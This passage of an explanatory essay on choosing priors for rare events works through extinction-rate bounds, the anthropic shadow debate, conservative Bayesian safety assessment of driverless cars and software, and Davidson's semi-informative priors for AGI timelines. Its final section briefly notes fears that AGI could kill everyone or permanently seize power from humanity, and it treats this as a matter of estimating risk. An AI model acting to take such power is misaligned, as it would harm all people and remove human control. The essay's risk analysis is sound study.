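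Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with evidence from outside the human record. The highest extinction rate they cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million years, or 1 in 560,000 per year. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once in 30 million years. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, but most of them probably do not threaten extinction. Human communities in South Africa continued to thrive after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

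The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. They cover asteroids, which early humans also faced, but not nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, his lower figure implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the weakest limit in the table. Modern conditions can also make a natural hazard worse. For example, air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local.

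### The anthropic shadow

Nobody could have discovered that humanity had died out. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that can destroy their observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that no one could observe.

Ćirković and colleagues use a model with two numbers, the probability P of a catastrophe and the probability Q that humanity survives it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a giant eruption in each period and a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 2,000 planets, 1,000 have an eruption. Life survives on 100 of those and on all 1,000 planets without an eruption. Among the 1,100 planets with survivors, only 1 in 11 has an eruption in its record, although the true chance was 1 in 2. Ćirković and colleagues therefore describe the true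 probability as 5.5 times the estimate based on the record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that observers should multiply the frequency they see by 5.5. Observers don't know the true chance of an eruption and have to infer it from the record. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are uncommon, and Thomas argues that this evidence exactly cancels the effect of the missing histories.

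A larger example shows how the two effects cancel. Take a million planets where the chance of an eruption is 1/2 per period and a million where it is 1/11. Life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After ten periods, life remains on about 2,500 planets in the first group and 426,000 in the second. Of these, 977 in the first group and 38,554 in the second have had exactly one eruption. Survivors in the first group are more likely to have this record, as Ćirković and colleagues would expect, but there are far fewer of them. An observer who finds one eruption in ten periods can therefore be nearly 98% confident that the chance on her planet is 1/11.

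The general argument takes one line. If there were k eruptions in n periods and life survived them all, the probability of that particular history is

(PQ)ᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = Qᵏ × Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The factor Qᵏ is the same for every value of P, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. This leaves the likelihood for an ordinary series of trials, which peaks at the observed frequency k/n. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, compares survival to the colour of the sky on a planet where catastrophes can change the sky's colour. In the essay's example, observers who see a blue sky learn nothing about the risk beyond what is already in the historical record.

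Ordinary survivorship bias is different because the sample is chosen from survivors. Suppose a researcher looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because she selected people who had lived to 100. If she had picked ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, that would have been very good evidence. Thomas thinks humanity's position is closer to the second case, since nobody searched the universe for a surviving species and then assigned us to it.

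Thomas supports this with an imaginary Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She could have observed the end of life here, so even a believer in the anthropic shadow should agree that she can take the Earth's record at face value. A human who knows the same history knows only one more thing, which is that he is the human and not the Martian. Thomas sees no reason why that should change the human's estimate of the eruption rate.

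Thomas acknowledges that one step is controversial. Some philosophers start from an observer who knows that she exists but not who she is. They argue that when she learns her identity, she should think worlds with fewer people more likely than she did before, because any particular person is a larger share of a small population. On that view, the number of people who ever live affects even ordinary estimates of chance. Thomas prefers to match beliefs to known chances in normal situations and accept whatever that implies for the observer who doesn't know who she is.

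Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the shadow by modelling how long a species takes to produce members who can study its past. If such observers arise by chance at a constant rate, the correction at most roughly doubles the upper limits. The 10% limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the one-in-a-million limit from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The effect is small because a species at high risk of extinction would have to produce observers quickly or not at all, so those observers would find that their species had only a short history.

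The correction is much larger if observers always need almost exactly 200,000 years to appear. Every surviving species would then find a record at least that long, whatever its extinction rate, so after the correction the record would provide no evidence about that rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed schedule implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

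Thomas would not correct the limits even then. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take as given that humanity survived long enough to produce observers, but this survival is part of the evidence against a high extinction rate. If F(t) is the probability that observers appear within t years, given that humanity lasts that long, the probability of all the evidence is F(t) × exp(−μt). F(t) does not depend on μ, so the original limits do not change.

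Tegmark and Bostrom's objection to the collider report relied on the same kind of correction. They argued that the Earth's survival was weak evidence of safety because no one could have observed its destruction. If Thomas is right, the report did not have that flaw, and Ord and colleagues need another example of a mistake in an important safety argument.

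## Testing how far the conclusion depends on the prior

The corrections in the last section all require judgments on which people can reasonably disagree, such as how much weight to give the possibility that the event cannot happen. An analyst who cannot settle a disagreement can still find out whether it matters by repeating the calculation with each prior that an informed person could defend. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. Because the estimate will nearly always change, it is more useful to check whether the decision changes.

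Suppose a water company has used a new type of valve for 100 valve-years without a failure. A failure would cost $1 million, and a backup that prevents the loss costs $2,000 a year per valve, so the backup is worth buying if the annual chance of failure is above 0.2%. The uniform prior gives a chance of 0.98%, the Jeffreys prior 0.50% and Kerman's neutral prior 0.33%. The highest estimate is about three times the lowest, but the backup is worth buying under all three. An engineer who knows the manufacturer's older valves might start from Beta(1, 999), which gives 0.09%, so she would not buy the backup.

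The company can then find the prior at which its decision changes. If the prior has one virtual event, the estimate falls below the 0.2% threshold once the prior has more than 399 virtual years without a failure, which means a prior mean below 1 in 400. The engineer and her colleagues therefore only need to discuss whether the older valves justify expecting less than one failure in 400 years. If the backup cost $500 a year, the threshold would be 0.05%. The company would then buy the backup under all four priors and could skip the discussion.

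The result of this test depends on which priors the analyst includes. A list of only standard formulas leaves out what the engineer knows. If the analyst includes every conceivable prior, though, every decision will turn out to depend on the prior. Writing the list before calculating anything helps prevent people from dropping a prior because of the answer it gives.

### Checking what a prior predicts

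A prior predictive check can help decide which priors belong on the list. The analyst averages the probability of each possible record over a prior to see what data that prior would have led someone to expect.

For 100 valve-years, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both predict an average of 50 failures. The probability of a record without failures is about 1% under the uniform prior and 5.6% under the Jeffreys prior. Beta(1, 999) predicts an average of 0.1 failures, and the probability of a record without failures is 91%. No company would install a valve that it expected to fail every other year, so neither the uniform nor the Jeffreys prior describes what this company believed. The company could still keep them on the list as conventional defaults.

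Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, point out that any model can produce data that lead to a misleading posterior, even when the calculation is correct. Someone who started with a flat prior over countries' shares of the world's births, and who knew she was born in Monaco but knew nothing else about countries, would put a probability of 3/4 on Monaco having more births than the United States. The usual reassurance is that the model gives such data a low probability beforehand. Brewer and colleagues advise changing the model if this probability seems too low. Here the flat prior is at fault, because Monaco's true share is about four in a million, and with 200 countries the prior gives any one of them less than a 0.1% chance of having so small a share.

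The check works best with imagined records or data from earlier cases. An analyst who adjusts the prior until it predicts the current record, and then updates on that same record, counts the data twice.

### How readily life arises

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years after the planet became habitable. Many scientists have taken this as a sign that life arises easily wherever conditions are right. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested how much of that conclusion comes from the prior.

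They treat the origin of life as a Poisson process with an unknown rate of λ per billion years, so the chance that life has begun within x billion years is 1 − exp(−λx). They also allow for survivorship. If intelligent observers take a long time to evolve, they can find themselves only on a planet where life began early enough. In one version of the model, life had to begin within 3 billion years of the Earth becoming habitable, and the evidence shows that it began within 0.2 billion. The likelihood is then

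[1 − exp(−0.2λ)] ÷ [1 − exp(−3λ)]

For very high rates this is close to 1, and for very low rates it is close to 0.2/3, or 1/15. The early start therefore favours a very high rate over a very low one by 15 to 1. But it does not favour one low rate over another, so one origin per trillion years fits the data as well as a rate a billion times lower.

Spiegel and Turner compared three priors. The first is uniform in the rate λ, up to 1,000 origins per billion years. The second is uniform in the average waiting time, 1/λ. The third is log-uniform in the rate, with three alternative lower cutoffs that correspond roughly to life arising once per 200 stars, once per galaxy and once in the observable universe. The table applies the likelihood above to each prior. Its last column adds a hypothetical discovery that life also began independently on Mars, within 500 million years of Mars becoming habitable.

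| Prior | Chance that λ is below 1, before any data | After the Earth's early start | After a second origin on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the rate | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| Log-uniform, once per 200 stars | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Log-uniform, once per galaxy | 79% | 24% | 1% |
| Log-uniform, once in the observable universe | 88% | 38% | 1% |
| Uniform in the waiting time | 99.9% | 99.4% | 45% |

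(For the second row, Spiegel and Turner report about 12% after the Earth's early start, but these inputs give 9%.)

In the first and last rows, the prior already implies the conclusion, and the Earth's record hardly changes it. A prior predictive check would have shown this in advance. Before any data, the prior uniform in the rate gives a 99.5% chance that life begins within 200 million years, and the prior uniform in the waiting time gives a 0.2% chance. According to Spiegel and Turner, an influential 2002 paper by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis found strong evidence that life is common, largely because its method contained an implicit uniform prior.

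Spiegel and Turner prefer the log-uniform prior, but the result depends on the lower cutoff, as it did for the contrast agent. Finding a second origin of life would remove this problem, because a second origin would be improbable if the rate were low, and no observer's existence depends on it. All three log-uniform priors would then give 1%.

### What changed in Kipping's analyses

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, also found that the results from a log-uniform prior depended on its cutoff. He therefore compared two extreme hypotheses instead of estimating the rate. One was that life arises much faster than the Earth's record requires, and the other was that it arises much more slowly. He also treated the time intelligence takes to evolve as unknown, whereas Spiegel and Turner had assumed fixed values for it.

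Let T be the total time for which the Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and let t be the delay before the first evidence of life. Assume that intelligence usually evolves slowly, which Kipping shows is the least favourable case for fast life. If life is also slow to arise, but both happened within T, then every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than T is equally probable. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2. The evidence puts the wait for life between 0 and t, and the wait for intelligence within a window also of length t, so the probability of the evidence is t² divided by T²/2, or 2t²/T². If life is fast, the wait for life is close to zero and only the wait for intelligence is uncertain, so the probability is t/T. Dividing this by the probability for slow life gives odds of T/(2t) in favour of fast life.

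The odds therefore rise as geologists and biologists find evidence of earlier life. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) added a new estimate of the age of the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all present life descends.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Delay t in billions of years | Odds for fast over slow |
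|---|---|---|---|
| Australian microfossils | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil mats in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians conventionally call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence. Kipping also varied his other inputs. The odds stay above 11 to 1 however long the Earth remains habitable, and they reach 10 to 1 even if an unknown civilisation already existed 535 million years ago. He warns that the new date may not survive scrutiny and that Earth-like conditions may be rare.

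Kipping sounds much more confident than Spiegel and Turner mainly because he asked a different question. The newer date raised his odds, but their likelihood had already favoured fast life by 15 to 1, slightly more than his. Odds between two extreme hypotheses do not depend on how a prior spreads its weight over the rates, so people with different priors can agree on them. But to conclude that life probably arises fast, one must also say how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. Odds of 13 to 1 imply a 93% probability of fast life for someone who started at 50%, and about 12% for someone who started at 1%. Fast life is the more probable hypothesis only if its prior probability was above 1 in 14, or 7%. A chemist who thinks that life requires an extraordinary accident could well start below that.

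*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) gives a probability above 91% that life arises quickly on Earth-like planets, again assuming equal prior probabilities. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities. They discuss a likelihood, proposed by Brewer in 2008, that treats the date of life's origin as known exactly. If life began after a delay of 0.5 billion years, the best-supported rate is about two origins per billion years, but the data are only 3.3 times as probable at that rate as at a rate near zero.

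### Working with a set of priors

An analyst who cannot choose between several priors can also keep them all and report an interval. This approach, called imprecise probability, represents a person's belief as a set of priors. The lowest and highest probabilities in the set are called the lower and upper probability. The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of this kind in 1991.

His imprecise Dirichlet model, published in 1996, applies it to counts. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the model fixes the prior's total strength at s virtual trials but allows its mean to be anything between 0 and 1. After r events in n trials, the predictive probability lies between

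r/(n + s) and (r + s)/(n + s)

Walley suggested a value of 1 or 2 for s. Before any trials the interval runs from 0 to 1, which seems a fair description of ignorance. After n trials without an event it runs from 0 to s/(n + s). For the water company's valves, that is 0% to 0.99% if s is 1 and 0% to 1.96% if s is 2. Both intervals contain the 0.2% threshold, so whether the company should buy the backup still depends on the choice of prior. If a valve failed in the 101st year, the interval with s = 1 would become 0.98% to 1.96%, and buying would be the better choice under every prior in the set.

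The lower end stays at zero however long the record runs without an event, because the set includes priors with almost no virtual events. The upper end depends on s, which the analyst has to choose. If the set allowed every value of s, the interval would run from 0 to 1 after any record. For example, after 100 years without an event, a prior worth 10,000 virtual years with a mean of 99% still gives a 98% chance of failure in the next year, and stronger priors give chances even closer to 100%. Analysts who use sets of priors must therefore still exclude some priors, and they need reasons for doing so.

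### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical systems often have good evidence for a few statements about the failure rate, but not for a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those statements. The assessor considers every prior consistent with them and uses the one least favourable to the claim being tested. If the claim holds under that prior, it holds under all the others too.

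*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company designs its cars to be a hundred times safer. Before road testing, its assessor states only her confidence q that the cars meet this goal and a lower limit on their fatality rate. The limit is above zero because even a perfect driving system cannot prevent every burst tyre.

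Let g be the goal and h the human rate, both per mile. The assessor wants to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, so she looks for the prior that makes this claim least probable after n miles without a fatality. A weight of q must lie at or below g. The record counts least in favour of the cars if all of this weight sits exactly at g, since lower rates would make a clean record more probable. The remaining 1 − q can lie anywhere above g. It does the most damage just above h, where the claim is false but a clean record is as probable as it can be. The worst prior therefore has only two points, and Bayes' rule gives

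P(at least as safe as humans) = q exp(−gn) ÷ [q exp(−gn) + (1 − q) exp(−hn)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = log[19(1 − q)/q] ÷ (h − g)

An assessor who is 90% confident in the design needs 69 million miles without a fatality, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical method, which the RAND Corporation used in its study, gives 275 million. That figure comes from the rule of three again, with n equal to about 3/h.

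The answers differ because the rule of three uses no prior and so gives no probability that the cars are safe. Zhao and colleagues require such a probability, so their mileage depends on how confident someone is before the test. Someone who is 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. Someone who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171. The two methods require the same mileage if the prior confidence is about 49%.

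No number of test miles can support a claim that the rate is below the goal, g. The assessor stated how confident she was that the rate is at or below g, but not how far below it might be. Her statement is consistent with a prior that puts the whole weight of q exactly at g. Under that prior, the probability that the rate is below g is zero before the test and stays zero after any number of miles. Testing can support claims slightly weaker than the goal, but they require many miles. To show that the rate is at most 10% above g, an assessor with 90% confidence would need about 69 billion clean miles, compared with 25 billion under the classical method.

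One fatality changes which prior is worst. To show a rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles after one fatality, Zhao and colleagues require 3.88 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, while the uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. The worst prior now puts the weight of q at the assessor's lower limit on the rate, because a car that safe would be extremely unlikely to have a fatality. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at one fatality per 10¹⁵ miles. If they had set it at one per 10¹² miles, the requirement would fall to 2.2 billion. The limit had no effect on the miles required with a clean record, but it has a large effect after a fatality.

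The method also does not show how anyone could justify 90% confidence. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved free of safety faults. They place most hope in simple backup systems that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The calculation also assumes a constant risk per mile, although companies update their software during testing. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

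### When the worst prior learns nothing

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) apply the same approach to software that acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They look for the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m demands correctly.

Under a uniform prior, 4,602 successful tests give a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the weights that this prior gives to three ranges of failure chance: below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior with those three weights, the same claim requires 46,861 successful tests. That prior puts the top range's weight at a failure chance of about 1 in 4,200, which is low enough that a system could pass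 many tests but high enough that it could still fail in the next 46 demands. The way the uniform prior spreads its weight within the ranges therefore reduces the required testing by about nine-tenths. As an assessor divides the ranges more finely, the number of tests required under the worst prior approaches the number required under the uniform prior.

If the assessor specifies too little about the prior, a single failure can make the claim impossible to support. Suppose the assessor gives weights to only two ranges of failure chance, one low and one high. The worst prior can place all the low range's weight on a failure chance of exactly zero, which the observed failure rules out. It can then place the remaining weight close to certain failure, so the lowest probability of future success is zero, even after millions of successful tests. Three ranges avoid this result, but the probability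 can still stay too low. In the example with 46 demands, if the top range starts above about 1 in 4,600, no number of later successes can restore the 99% after one failure.

Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, arguing that it shows which unfavourable possibilities the assessor's evidence does not exclude. That is fair, but a regulator choosing between two imperfect systems may learn little from a worst case of zero for both. The worst prior for a limit on the failure rate also differs from the worst prior for the next 46 demands, so an assessor cannot use one pessimistic prior for every claim.

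### What to report

A report on a rare event should state the prior and the reasons for it, the record and how the analyst counted it, the range of answers that other defensible priors give, and the value at which the decision changes. That value is often the most useful item for readers who disagree with the author.

For example, suppose a company's cars have driven 100 million miles without a fatality, and a regulator requires 95% probability that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With the goal and the worst-case prior described above, an assessor who was 90% confident before the test would be 96% confident after it, while one who was 10% confident would be 25% confident. Meeting the requirement takes a prior confidence of at least 87%. The regulator can ask whether the company's design reviews and simulations justify that much confidence and, if they don't, how many more miles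 would be needed. After 200 million miles without a fatality, the required prior confidence would fall to 69%.

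## A worked case: when artificial general intelligence arrives

In 2021 nobody had built AGI, although researchers had been trying for more than 60 years, and no earlier invention was an obvious guide to how long AGI would take. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used little more than these facts to estimate when it would arrive. The report, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, goes through most of the steps described so far.

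Davidson required AGI to match humans at no greater cost than paying a human, but it could be several programs instead of one. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much research and computing power the field has used and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. He asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

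### Why Laplace's rule fails here

If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021, after 64 years without it, and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Neither number looks absurd, but the same rule applied in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year and a 10/11, or 91%, chance of arriving within ten years. The Jeffreys prior would have given 82% within ten years.

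People in 1956 had good reason to expect a longer wait, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule doesn't account for this and lowers the probability of success only as failures accumulate. Davidson compares using the rule here to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, as it did for Ada and Byron's earthquakes. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

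### Four inputs

Davidson kept the Beta prior but let the analyst choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first trial produces AGI. The number of virtual successes, v, is how many successes the prior counts before any trial is observed. The start date and the trial definition together determine how many failures have occurred.

In a Beta(a, b) prior, v is a and f is a/(a + b), so a + b equals v/f. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is therefore

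v/(v/f + n) = 1/(1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule sets f = 1/2 and v = 1. In the denominator, 1/f reflects how hard the task seemed beforehand, and n/v reflects the failures since. With f = 1/300 and v = 1, 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because 64 failures are unsurprising for something that seemed so difficult.

The formula also makes the forecast depend much less on the length of a trial, provided that the analyst chooses f to match a belief about a fixed period, such as a 25% chance of success within 100 years. Switching from yearly to monthly trials then lowers f but barely changes the forecast.

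### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson used four reference classes to choose f for a calendar year. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 such successes, which took a median of 75 years. To allow for the failed fields that the list leaves out, he made a conservative estimate of 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort. His optimistic estimate was 1/50, which gives a 50% chance within 50 years.

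Technologies that transformed work and society suggested an upper limit of 1/130, assuming that history contains only two comparable cases. Notable mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he thought they resembled AGI least. About 1 in 170 of the conjectures still open were solved each year. He also considered the other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Applying values of f above 1/100 to all of them might predict implausibly many breakthroughs.

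He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all four arguments fairly weak. He thought someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

To choose v, he asked how much a record of failure should change someone's mind. Suppose f is 1/100 and 100 years pass without success. The yearly chance then falls to 1/1100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. He considered the drop much too large when v is 0.1 and much too small when v is 10, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

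### Results by calendar year

With v = 1, the yearly chances of failure cancel when multiplied together, leaving

P(AGI within m years, after n years without it) = m/(1/f + n + m − 1)

For f = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. The table shows how the other inputs change the result. The later start date, 2000, is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's.

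| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 (v = 1, start in 1956) | With v = 0.5 | With a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% | 12% |

The choice of f matters far more than the other two. (A summary of the report, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives the best guess for f as 4%. That value would make the chance of AGI by 2036 about 15%, whereas the summary's own table has 4%. The original report's value is 1/300.)

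People have arguably been trying to automate their work since ancient times. Starting the count in 5000 BC and weighting every year equally would reduce the central estimate to 0.2%. But technology advanced much more slowly then, so an ancient year should count for less than a modern one. When Davidson weighted the years by estimated technological progress, the period before 1956 was equivalent to only 139 modern years, and the estimate was 3.1%.

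He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against its arriving soon. Someone who put the chance by 2036 at 1% would have to believe that AGI had looked extremely difficult from the start. This failure mainly counts against high values of f, since people who thought AGI would be easy should have expected it by now.

### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI so far. He based this on a common economic model of research,

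dA/dt = δLA^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is below 1, as evidence from other fields suggests, integrating gives A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years. Each 1% increase in R then raises A by the same percentage. The remaining assumption is that each such rise has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

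He set the new first-trial probability so that the forecast would match the calendar-year one if AI research grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. Publication counts suggested that it was growing by about 11%. At that rate, each calendar year counts as about 2.5 years of 4.3% growth (log 1.11/log 1.043). The record becomes 159 such years without AGI, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. The extra future trials raise the estimate by more than the extra failures lower it.

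His last definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. To set the first-trial probability, he had to compare computing power with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for one image-recognition task by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings, in seven years. Total research roughly doubled in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

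He averaged these results with three methods based on biology. One assumed a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. The other two used an estimate of all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, and began counting failures only when training runs became large enough to run and test a brain-sized program. The average was 15%, partly because the late start excluded most of the failures.

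| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| Combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the combined central estimate, he gave each trial definition an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updated the weights to reflect that AGI had not arrived by 2020, which counts most against the versions that made early success likely. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

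Updating the weights can change the estimate a good deal. Suppose someone starts with equal weights on f = 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, using calendar years. With fixed weights, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5%. Updating on 64 years without AGI reduces the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7%, and the chance falls to 5.4%.

### Objections to the model

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the model's conclusions worthless. He argued that the earliest attempts at an invention have essentially no chance of success, and that success becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. On this view, AGI has no clear first trial, and the chance of success varies from trial to trial.

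Another commenter replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for his light bulb's filament and would have succeeded sooner if he had tried carbonised cotton earlier. The critic answered that inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying, and that others had patented bulbs some 40 years before Edison did. A constant chance of success may describe Edison's search for a filament, but it doesn't describe the whole history of electric light well.

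Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic. He suggests that people who think success was impossible at first could choose a later start date. He also tested models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these models, the yearly chance starts near zero, rises for several decades and slowly declines. When he kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%, requiring two achievements raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. The critic is therefore right that the assumption overstates the chance in the early years, but correcting this raises the later forecast somewhat.

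By design, these models leave out the state of AI research, so they make no assumption about how many of the achievements remain. Knowing that number would change the answer much more. Suppose three independent achievements are all still missing after 64 years, and Laplace's rule applies to each. Each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance of all three is only 0.8%. Someone who knew that only one step remained, and that researchers were close to it, would give a much higher figure than 8%.

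Davidson thinks that another probability distribution with similar inputs would change his result by less than a factor of two, though he says his argument for this is not conclusive. This argument concerns the shape of the distribution and does not make up for the missing evidence. He acknowledges that his near-term probabilities were too high, because the systems of 2020 were plainly not close to AGI. For readers sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025, he recalculated on that assumption, and the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

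He also answered the worry that such a model would make almost anything seem likely, including turning lead into gold by alchemy. An analyst would use different inputs for alchemy, with a much earlier start, little current research and more weight on its being impossible. But a slightly harder definition of AGI would probably lead to the same judgments about f, so the model cannot distinguish well between similar milestones.

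### Forecasts that use evidence of progress

By 2026 forecasters had seen AI systems write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and carry out long tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported the views of AI experts and of people with outstanding forecasting records. Metaculus, a website that collects users' predictions, listed two relevant questions in July 2026. The definitions and conditions differ considerably.

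| Forecast | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, central estimate | Programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, given no AGI by 2020 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance that most panellists will agree it exists before 2100; if so, median year 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
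| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests that includes a Turing test, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies partly on measured trends. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026), estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. This trend is evidence about the rate of progress, and Davidson's isolated person never receives such evidence. The trend does not directly show when a system will meet any of these definitions, and someone still has to judge how long the tasks must be.

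Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. A system could pass the Metaculus tests and still be unable to do many jobs. But the panel's forecast is much higher than Davidson's even though their definitions are roughly equally demanding. Multiplying the experts' 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although survey medians do not combine exactly. According to Epoch AI, Davidson's central distribution gives about 11% by 2050. Counting the five further years without AGI lowers that to about 8%.

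The difference comes mostly from evidence that his model excludes by design. In the calendar-year version with f = 1/300, five more years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/369. The result would be the same if AI had made no progress in those years. The computing-power version responds to larger training runs, but it counts those that don't produce AGI as additional failures, however capable the resulting systems are.

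A deliberately ignorant prior is therefore useful as a forecast only until people have better evidence about how close the goal is. Davidson made the same point with the next iPhone. Nobody needs such a prior once Apple has announced the release date. AGI has no announced date, and 2026 forecasts differ by almost two decades even among those about fully general systems. Still, measurements of current AI capabilities provide enough evidence that nobody should still use 8%, or even the updated 4.6%, as a final estimate for 2036.

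The prior can still show how strong the newer evidence must be. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 50% requires evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the recent progress is only five times as likely should raise the probability to about 19%. They should not count growing computing power twice, once as additional trials and again as a reason to expect faster progress.

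## Prior estimates of catastrophe from AI

Some researchers fear that AGI could kill everyone or permanently take power away from humanity. Neither has ever happened, so any estimate of the risk depends heavily on a prior.

Published estimates range from less than 0.01% to near-certainty, partly because they cover different outcomes and time periods. Some are for extinction, meaning that no humans survive, while others are for existential catastrophe, which also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Some estimates stop at 2070 or 2100, and others have no end date.

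### Five reference classes

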